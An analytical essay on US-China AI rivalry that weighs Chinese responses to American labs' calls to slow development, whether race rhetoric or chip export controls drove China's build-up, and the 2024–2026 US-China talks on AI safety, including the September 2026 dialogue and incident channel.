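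Global Times spent the rest of the week on the American debate about whether to slow down AI development. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had said that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium. The experts in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, thought that his position and Amodei's were both essentially about containing China, even though they sound like opposites.

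Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological hegemony and that the companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies that had spent enormous sums without getting an overwhelming lead.

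The experts were right that Johnson and Amodei both wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Amodei had said so openly. But only Amodei's plan would slow the best American models, and that difference should matter to a Chinese competitor. If "slow down" and "do not stop" are both evidence of containment, it is hard to think of an American statement about the speed of AI that wouldn't be. Some American analysts have the same problem when they treat every Chinese use of AI as a step toward AGI.

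Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Commerce Ministry, told Qi that Americans assume "that other countries will do to them what they would do to others". His remark describes well how a spiral can start, and suggests why American restraint might fail to reassure people who already believe the Americans are trying to trick them, as the Soviet biological weapons scientists believed Nixon was.

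Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). His view is closer to that of the American critics of race talk.

### "Strategic infrastructure"

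Liu Shaoshan, who runs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilization, Liu said, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. The company then matters more to policymakers, new competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and investors value the company more highly.

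Liu's point resembles what American critics say about who profits from the race, and it has the same limitation, since a warning can be both profitable and true. The point also applies in China, where the chairman of the Bank of China has called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security. Chinese labs may benefit from that belief without talking about beating America themselves.

If many people in Beijing agree with Liu, one version of the self-fulfilling prophecy becomes less likely. In Werner's account, China races because its leaders believe the labs' claims about permanent advantage. Those claims give leaders no reason to start a crash program if they think the labs are exaggerating to raise their share price. Leaders who see a containment plan do have a reason to act, but they would most need their own supply of chips, which they would want with or without superintelligence.

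Chinese journalists also drew on American sources to question the labs. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes David Sacks, by then a former White House official, calling the proposed slowdown "regulatory capture", which means using regulation to protect established companies. It also cites The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, and lists Anthropic's deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

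Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan, objected in the same article that safety tests and third-party audits would burden smaller companies more than the leaders. Less than three weeks earlier, in August, Yuyuan Tantian had made audit rules for American labs a condition of talks. The two views are compatible, since a latecomer can want its bigger rivals inspected without wanting to bear the cost of inspections itself. But the proposal to put outside evaluators inside every leading American lab at least partly met Yuyuan Tantian's demand, and the Global Times experts did not acknowledge this.

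All these articles were written in English for foreign readers. They moved quickly from Amodei's motives to the virtues of China's free models, which Global Times said people had downloaded more than 10 billion times. On the weekend of the essay, Xi was at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, announcing plans for a shared open-source AI community with other developing countries. An editor who wanted to promote those plans would have had reason to attack Amodei whether the essay had alarmed China's leaders or they had never heard of it. The articles are good evidence of how Beijing wants foreigners to see American labs, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

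An article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), takes up the critics' theory. It quotes OpenAI's description of AI as a race that America "can and must win" and warns that such stories can become "performative" by making both sides speed up. The article calls for caution, because Paraná is an outside contributor and the argument suits a magazine that would like to blame American language for the rivalry. Paraná also writes that "American restrictions and acceleration" reinforce China's drive for self-reliance, and these are policies and products more than speeches.

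### Catching up first

Huawei responded to the calls for a slowdown with less suspicion. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the company, said that people in the Chinese market probably felt the risks of AI much less keenly than people in the American industry, according to an October 8 report on the Chinese news site ifeng.com. He said Chinese developers' first priority was to catch up. Xu expected that once their models were good enough, the developers would sense the dangers for themselves and reach the same judgment as the leading American companies. He added that the industry needed to balance development against risk and make sure AI served good ends.

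The report paraphrases Xu and doesn't say where he was speaking. Huawei also sells the chips that Chinese labs would use to catch up, so he had a commercial interest in encouraging them. Still, as reported, he treated the warnings as something American labs had learned from building stronger models, and did not accuse Amodei of bad faith. His reason for China to hurry was that it was behind, which he could have said even if no American had ever mentioned a race.

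Xu's position fits badly with Amodei's rule that American labs may slow down only by the length of their lead. If Chinese labs followed Xu's advice and caught up before they considered slowing down, the American lead would be gone, and the rule would not allow the Americans to slow down at all. Each side would be willing to slow down only when the other wasn't, unless they agreed to do it together.

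Chinese labs have meanwhile moved closer to the technology that worries Amodei most. In November jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The same post offers the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, it helps explain their calm, because people who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to race for permanent dominance or to slow down for fear of losing control.

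### The Hong Kong forum

The frankest replies came from Chinese scientists at a forum on December 2, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. By then Amodei and Altman had both published new essays saying that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Ma had predicted in September that no company would slow down, and outsiders had only the executives' word that these two had.

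"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI and who sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the South China Morning Post report that contains the remark. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao also argued that regulators should not hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another" and should concentrate on making systems trustworthy.

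But Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement for a similar reason, so they disagree less than readers might think from headlines about Chinese scientists rejecting a slowdown. They differ mainly on whether to limit progress on all frontier systems or only on those that show dangerous abilities.

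Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI and chaired the discussion, raised a difficulty for Gao's approach. The companies that build the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, in which case a rule that applies only to dangerous systems may take effect too late. This is one of the better arguments for a general slowdown, and a Chinese scholar made it at a meeting that was in the news for China's refusal to slow down.

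Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace of AI, which he thought evidence and market forces should determine. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and wanted companies to be required to report AI accidents. He also suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents to report to each other.

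Xinhua, the state news agency, gave its Chinese readers a more harmonious account of the Hong Kong event. Its report quotes university leaders on trust and cooperation, and the city's justice secretary on Hong Kong's value as a bridge to the rest of the world, but doesn't mention the argument over slowing down. Perhaps the reporter covered only the opening speeches, but anyone who judged Chinese opinion by Xinhua alone would have missed that argument, which was the most informative part of the day.

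Gao, Gong and Xue also provided the closest thing to a test of how China would respond to American restraint alone. Amodei's September essay couldn't show this because it asked for both a slowdown and chip controls. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis described how this combination looked from Beijing. If the United States wants China's help with frontier AI safety while denying it the chips to build frontier AI, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Altman's post endorsed pacing without mentioning China, but it appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay, and Global Times treated the executives' statements as one "collective call".

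At least as Kanchwala reports them, the objections in Hong Kong had little to do with chips. Gao would probably have opposed a general slowdown even without export controls, because he thinks development should come first. Gong might have been more open to one if scientists or regulators had proposed it. But both spoke after years of American restrictions, and neither speaks for the government. An American lab would have to slow down in a way outsiders could check, without asking Washington for measures against China, to show how Beijing would respond to restraint alone, and Amodei was still asking for chip controls in November.

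## Whether words or chip controls drive China's build-up

Chinese ministries mostly make threats in response to US government actions, but that doesn't show that American policy decides what China builds. China was subsidizing chips and planning for AI before American labs began warning of a race. This effort was well under way when the US imposed the chip controls of October 2022, and most public talk about racing to AGI came after that.

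### Four explanations

The build-up may simply be long-standing industrial policy. If so, the spending should have started before the Americans did anything and grown fairly steadily since, and it should continue when Washington relaxes its rules.

Chinese companies may instead be reacting to one another and to American technical success. If so, activity should jump after a demonstration such as ChatGPT, companies should move before the government does, and much of the money should go into models and products.

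Export controls should have a narrower effect. Beijing would spend most on whatever it can no longer buy abroad and little extra on what it still can. Its spending would rise soon after each new restriction.

If race rhetoric were driving China's build-up, China's leaders would be acting on the belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest. They would direct money and chips toward AGI, probably in a few very large projects, and they would have started after Americans made that argument.

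All four could be partly true. Rhetoric could also work through the controls, if talk of a race persuaded American officials to impose them.

### What came first

Most of the dates for China below come from American Affairs and from *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specializes in China.

| Date | American companies and government | China |
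|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | | First national chip fund; first mention of AI in a national policy document |
| 2016–17 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the world's best Go players | National AI plan; Huawei's first AI chip |
| 2019 | Washington restricts sales to Huawei | Second chip fund |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Politburo statement on general AI (April 2023) |
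| October 2023 | Tighter controls | Government encourages vouchers for computing time (December) |
| May 2024 | | Third chip fund |
| June–July 2024 | Aschenbrenner's essay and Altman's op-ed | |
| January 2025 | Wang's "AI war" advertisement | DeepSeek's R1; national AI fund |
| April 2025 | Block on Nvidia's H20 chip | Xi calls for self-reliance in AI |
| July–September 2025 | H20 sales resume; White House plan to win the race | AI Plus; regulators tell companies to avoid Nvidia |

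China's first chip fund and its 2017 plan came before the October 2022 chip controls and nearly all the race rhetoric. Altman reportedly made his claim about a Chinese AGI project in 2017 too, but in private.

AlphaGo is more likely to have influenced the plan. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017, and the State Council published its plan that July. Two months is very little time to write a national strategy, so the second match probably came too late to matter much. The first could have made the plan more ambitious. But American Affairs traces the government's interest in AI to its Internet Plus plan of 2015, before either match.

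ChatGPT's effect is harder to separate from that of the controls because ChatGPT came out only a month after them, but the way Chinese companies responded helps distinguish the two. ChatGPT took many people in China by surprise, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and so many companies then built language models that the Chinese called the rush the "battle of a hundred models". The controls would have given these companies a reason to look for other chips, but not to build chatbots.

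A source in the journalist Zhou's story about DeepSeek, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives a similar account of the company's young engineers. The source said Americans think China is trying to unseat them, but "young people were inspired by new technology developments such as OpenAI." Chinese AI companies were also competing with one another for customers, and *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls this competition "brutal." Beijing helped them by keeping the leading Western models out of the country, so policy contributed even to this commercial competition.

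The broader pattern of Chinese AI policy also suggests that ChatGPT influenced Beijing more than speeches did. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that since 2017 Beijing has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on the state of the economy and how advanced it thinks Chinese technology is. ChatGPT was enough to show Chinese officials that they were behind, even without Altman's speeches.

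### Where the chip money went

China's national chip funds are the best place to look for an effect of the controls, because their sizes are public. MERICS puts the first fund at 139 billion yuan, the second at 204 billion and the third at 340 billion (about $47.5 billion).

The second fund was 47% bigger than the first, and the third was 67% bigger than the second. If the third had grown by only 47%, it would have been about 299 billion yuan, or 41 billion less than it was. By this rough calculation, the October 2022 controls and everything else that changed in those years account for about an eighth of the third fund. Two increases are too few to establish a trend, and the calculation leaves out spending by local governments and Huawei, which may have risen faster. Still, the controls seem more likely to have enlarged the program than to have created it.

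Part of the earlier increase may also have been a reaction to the United States. In 2019 Washington put Huawei on a list of companies that Americans need a license to supply. It later barred Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips and had made Huawei's AI chips. The American dispute with Huawei was then mainly about telephone networks and sanctions on Iran, so if the dispute spurred China's chip program, it did so for reasons that had little to do with fear of Chinese AGI.

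According to MERICS, Beijing gives its heaviest support to semiconductors. It leaves the software for building models largely to big technology companies, and gives models and applications much less direct help. This division is also roughly what one would expect if Beijing were responding to the controls, since Washington restricts chips but can't easily restrict software that anyone can download. Chip factories cost far more than software, so Beijing might have divided its money in much the same way without any controls. But if Aschenbrenner's writing had persuaded Beijing to try to build superintelligence first, one would expect nearly the opposite division.

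Local subsidies suggest that officials prefer Chinese chips but are not in a panic to replace foreign ones. Beijing's city government refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese-made hardware and 30% on foreign hardware, according to American Affairs. The city would presumably not subsidize the use of Nvidia's chips if it were determined to break with the company.

The clearest change after the controls was in officials' stated goals. MERICS notes that earlier Chinese documents on AI called for international cooperation. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that the country needed an "independent and controllable" AI system, from chips to software. MERICS concludes that the controls "reinforced" Beijing's belief that depending on foreigners for AI was a security risk. "Reinforced" seems accurate, because the same belief had already motivated the first chip fund in 2014.

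### Why Washington restricted the chips

If American officials imposed the chip controls because AI companies had told them about a race with China, the companies could be responsible for some of China's build-up even if nobody in Beijing read their op-eds.

Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls in Joe Biden's White House, discussed his reasons in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Between 2018 and 2020, he became convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, and he made that case in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020. For him, the strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, was further evidence.

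So Amodei probably influenced the 2022 controls more through his research than through his comments on China. The paper was about how to train language models. If OpenAI had published the same research and never mentioned a race, Buchanan and his colleagues could have drawn the same conclusion.

They gave the public other reasons, including the use of advanced chips to model nuclear weapons and break codes. Buchanan says these reasons were "completely true" and that the policy doesn't "need AGI assumptions". He may be right, but his own conviction came from watching AI improve. He was also defending his own work three years later, and had good reason to make it look sound under any assumptions.

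Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described a simpler motive for the chip controls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He did not want to give a competitor something it could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage over the United States. Large language models later changed his view of which chips could provide such an advantage. He also said that if AGI was coming, he would like the United States to "win that race", and that denying China computing power would help.

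AGI probably became a more important motive as the administration tightened the controls. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, Biden officials increasingly worried that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. It cites a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". By then, Sullivan had met the leaders of all the frontier labs, and he said that demonstrations of their models had made an impression on him. The labs therefore had a real chance to influence the later rules, though Sullivan also consulted skeptics, investors and academics.

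Broader worries about technology policy also contributed to the chip controls. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces them partly to an idea popular in Washington that America should use its hold on "choke point" technologies. People can believe that without thinking about AGI. Technology companies also had some part in the policy before the AI labs took it up, since the National Security Commission on AI, which had many members from industry, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021.

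Officials have since influenced AI companies too. Tarun Chhabra, another White House official behind the controls, now works for Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says the company emphasizes export controls because it thinks hardware will be America's advantage for the next several years.

I would expect the 2022 controls to have happened in much the same form without race rhetoric from the labs.

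The labs' talk more plausibly influenced the stricter rules that followed in 2023, 2024 and January 2025. By then, AGI had become a common topic in Washington, and the labs' leaders had access to the officials writing the rules.

American statements may also have changed how Beijing understood the controls. In September 2022, a few weeks before they took effect, Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in some technologies. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, thought the justification had since widened, from keeping chips out of weapons, to stopping China from building the best models, to making sure America could run ten times as many AI workers. Sullivan denied wanting to deprive Chinese people of AI doctors. But a Chinese official who heard the argument about AI workers could reasonably conclude that the controls targeted the whole economy.

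### The commerce secretary's remark

The best evidence that American words alone can change Chinese chip policy comes from the summer of 2025. In April, Washington had blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls, and in July it allowed them again. Explaining the decision on CNBC on July 15, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America would sell China only its "fourth best" chip and wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted by Tom's Hardware).

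The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found this "insulting". Three Chinese regulators then pushed companies harder to use domestic chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. By September, regulators had told the country's biggest technology companies not to buy any Nvidia AI chips, including a newer one made for China, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

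Lutnick's remark was probably not the only cause. Two weeks after it, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" security risks in the H20 (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Americans had been discussing whether to build tracking features or kill switches into exported chips, and Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese officials cited such risks when they pressed companies to stop buying. Tom's Hardware reports that China had been trying for several years to move away from foreign chips.

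Even if the remark did matter, it is poor evidence that the labs' race rhetoric matters too. Lutnick ran the department that decides which chips China can buy, so Beijing could learn much more about American policy from him than from an AI executive's op-ed. He also wasn't talking about a race to AGI, and China responded by giving up chips that would have helped its labs immediately, not by racing.

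The episode also counts against the idea that China will relax if Washington does. After the H20 decision loosened the controls, Beijing pushed harder for domestic chips, and it similarly limited imports of the more powerful H200. Beijing might have responded this way because it had always wanted its own chip industry, or because it had learned from the controls that Washington could cut off its supply at any time. If the second explanation is right, lifting the controls would not undo their effect.

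### Do the controls slow China more than they spur it?

Sullivan observes that people who warn that the chip controls provoke China also tend to argue that the controls don't work, and he sees a tension between the two claims. When Labenz compared the controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Sullivan replied that Chinese leaders seem to believe their own claims that they will soon make enough good chips, so they don't feel desperate.

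The critics can resolve this tension by separating the controls' short-term effects from their long-term ones. The controls could leave Chinese labs short of chips this year while guaranteeing Huawei the customers it needs to become a stronger competitor in ten years. Labenz thought they would be effective if AGI arrived within a few years, but was less sure about the 2030s. People who expect AGI soon therefore have more reason to support the controls.

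So far, the evidence that chip controls slow China is strong. MERICS reports that in 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips despite charging less. Huawei's chips crashed often, and DeepSeek considered the best of them inadequate for training. Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips or the fast memory they need, mainly because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of the equipment. Anthropic cites a more recent estimate that Huawei will fall even further behind Nvidia in 2027, which suggests that China is still losing ground in chips.

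There is also evidence that the controls spur China. Triolo writes that even Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission that recommended tighter controls, now basically admits that they accelerated Chinese progress. Fortune reported in August 2025 that Huawei might soon offer better chips than the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, which would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to switch. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider said in his interview with Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls came in. Chinese factories were apparently buying as much as they could before they lost access.

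The first group of facts is mostly about results, and this second group is mostly about effort. The controls can lead China to spend more on chips and still leave it with fewer of them for years. On the evidence up to late 2026, defenders of the controls are probably right about how much computing power China has, and critics are probably right that the controls made China more determined to do without America. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips will make the balance harder to judge, because some of China's shortage is now its own choice.

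Neither side has shown that the controls made China want AGI. A country that fears losing its supply of chips needs its own chip factories, whether it plans to use the chips to build superintelligence or to run steel mills.

Buchanan claims less for the controls than some of their supporters do. He says a lead in computing power only "buys us time", and that America gets no credit for a lead it fails to use.

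### Four readings of DeepSeek

Some critics think it is a mistake to separate words from chip controls in this way. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) argue that talk and infrastructure reinforce each other, because people use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which others then cite as proof of the race.

Their article summarizes their study of four groups of texts from the months after DeepSeek released R1: US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, discussions on Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They compared each group's interpretations of the model and the Nvidia chips behind it, under the themes of sovereignty, scale and openness.

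DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to be just weak enough to sell in China under US export controls. American officials concluded from the model's success that the controls were leaking. A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" them and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet took R1's success as proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

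Online commenters were less interested in national victory. Zhihu users cheered for DeepSeek, but engineers among them pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

R1 also needed far less computing power than people had assumed. Liu and Widder found that both governments still believed the country with the most data centers would win. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it even more urgent to build data centers and power plants.

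The study is good evidence that governments can fit almost any event into a story about a race, but much weaker evidence that the story causes their policies. By the time R1 came out, Washington had imposed its controls and tightened them twice, and China had announced all three chip funds, so nothing written about R1 could have caused those decisions. Officials who had settled on a policy for other reasons would also have interpreted R1 in whatever way supported it. To tell whether the story shaped a policy or only justified it, one would need records of how officials reached the decision, or a comparable technology that nobody described as a race.

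Published texts also depend on their audience. *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compares the People's Daily website's Chinese and Italian coverage of DeepSeek, because a state newspaper may tell its own citizens and foreigners different stories. Both versions may differ from what officials say to each other.

Chip controls are the main driver of the cycle that Liu and Widder describe. Washington restricts chips, a Chinese lab succeeds anyway, and both governments take this as a reason to continue. AI executives could help sustain the cycle, but it could also continue without them.

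### Experiments on race talk

An experiment can show whether a message changes readers' views, which a study of texts can't, because researchers assign the messages at random. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which Americans read different messages about an arms race with China and then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI. Most of the messages made little difference, but one reduced agreement by 27% and made people more likely to think that the country couldn't both invest in military AI and cooperate with China.

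So reading about an arms race didn't generally make people want to join one, and sometimes had the opposite effect. But a short message in a survey is much weaker than years of speeches and advertisements, and GovAI suggested testing op-eds and videos instead. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when few Americans had any experience of a capable AI model.

In more recent polls, Americans' answers depend heavily on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's view of a race for dominance. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% of Americans said it was not too important or not at all important for their country to lead the world in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that when voters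 had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Americans seem to like the idea of winning, but they seem less willing than their government to give up safety rules for it.

These results apply only to the American half of the argument. Similar experiments in China seem rare, and a survey of ordinary Chinese readers would reveal little about the few officials who decide how much to spend on chips.

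## Whether the race story has crowded out safety cooperation

Even if American talk of a race has little effect on what China builds, it could make the two governments less willing to work together on safety. Critics can point to several occasions when Americans avoided, penalized or attacked contact with Chinese AI institutions. But in September 2026, less than two weeks after Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

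### Contacts that Americans avoided or discouraged

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangers. Nine countries and the European Union joined, but China did not. China had no such institute then, but neither did Australia or Kenya, so that alone doesn't explain its absence. The organizers may simply have wanted to compare test results with governments they trusted, which they could have done without believing in a race to AGI.

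The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a better example for the critics. In March 2024 the academy, a nonprofit laboratory with government backing, helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They agreed on "red lines" that AI should never cross, such as copying itself without human approval. A year later the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that stops American companies from supplying an organization without a license. The department cited concerns about China's military modernization.

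The academy may do both military work and useful safety work, as Anthropic does. The blacklist doesn't forbid American scientists to talk to the academy's staff, but a cautious university may prefer that they don't. The academy also belongs to the association that China created in 2025 as its counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. So the United States has blacklisted a member of the body it would most naturally talk to about safety. This hinders cooperation, but the blacklisting came from a dispute over technology and the Chinese military that began before the labs' warnings about AGI.

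Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai that the White House's July 2025 plan had made life harder for Chinese advocates of guardrails. That remark is closer to the critics' theory because it concerns the effect of words. In the same plan, the White House called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI, which made safety rules something to compete over. But those advocates have not lost every argument since. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a revised safety framework that covered loss of human control, and a year later the party's theory journal published a warning about human survival.

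Race talk can also make meetings politically risky. Critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders over a 2026 panel on AI that included Chinese scientists. The panel went ahead, but a politician with a less secure seat might decide not to hold one. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the meetings that people never organized. Trump agreed to AI talks with China the same year, but that was probably easier for a president with his reputation than for a senator on the left.

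### Safety laws at home

Opponents of American safety laws regularly cite China. They said SB 1047, the California bill on testing powerful models, would help China win. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but he gave other reasons in his veto message, mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans, even though companies were invoking China more than ever by then.

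In mid-2025, supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies down and benefit China. The argument persuaded almost no senators, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump, who already wanted to limit the states' power over AI, signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified it partly by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy.

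These examples make it hard to say that race talk has prevented safety laws. It has probably weakened or delayed some, since legislators who expect to be accused of helping China have a reason to ask for less. But companies would have opposed the laws even without the China argument, as they oppose most rules that cost them money.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments had talked about AI before Trump returned to office, without much success. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the White House officials behind the chip controls, helped lead the American side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

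Biden and Xi did better in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, and neither gained a way to check the other's systems. Still, the two leaders had addressed a specific danger of AI, three days before a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Talk of a race was much louder by the time Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University thought the summit had helped put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, some of them American, were less sure what the new consultation channels would achieve.

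| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | Exchange of complaints and views; no second round |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Beijing | Discussion of guardrails |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, in New York | First AI talks within the trade negotiations |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
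| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | General support for safety; no public record that the dialogue met |

The most concrete agreement came when President Trump was talking almost daily about winning, so more race talk doesn't always mean less cooperation. But the timing doesn't prove that race talk is harmless, because too much else changed between 2024 and 2026. AI had become more frightening, and Trump wanted a trade deal.

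### What Trump and Xi agreed

The talks were under way before Amodei asked his industry to slow down on September 12. On September 7, a Chinese spokesperson said the two countries were in contact about AI, according to *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a report on the state news site 中国网. Two weekends later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese negotiators in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

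Xi then visited Washington, and on September 25 the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

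The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the governments had not necessarily agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese release, which Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarizes, describes the dialogue simply as being about artificial intelligence. The Chinese also promised the next round in November, while the Americans promised it by November. Otherwise the two accounts are nearly identical, which is good evidence that the governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel.

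They agreed on very little beyond that. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts about incidents serious enough to threaten national security, but that still leaves a lot to interpretation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what each government would have to tell the other. Neither side accepted inspections or limits on training or releasing models. Their militaries still had to sign a separate memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

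CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. That seems fair, since a channel can be useful even if it does nothing to make either country's models safer.

The White House quickly set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That remark is some of the best evidence for the critics, because Trump gave the race as his reason for not doing more even while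 meeting his main rival to discuss AI's dangers.

### What has happened since

On September 28 China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on October 8 when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

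Later that month the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could come out of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep people in command of them. A week later, no official had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

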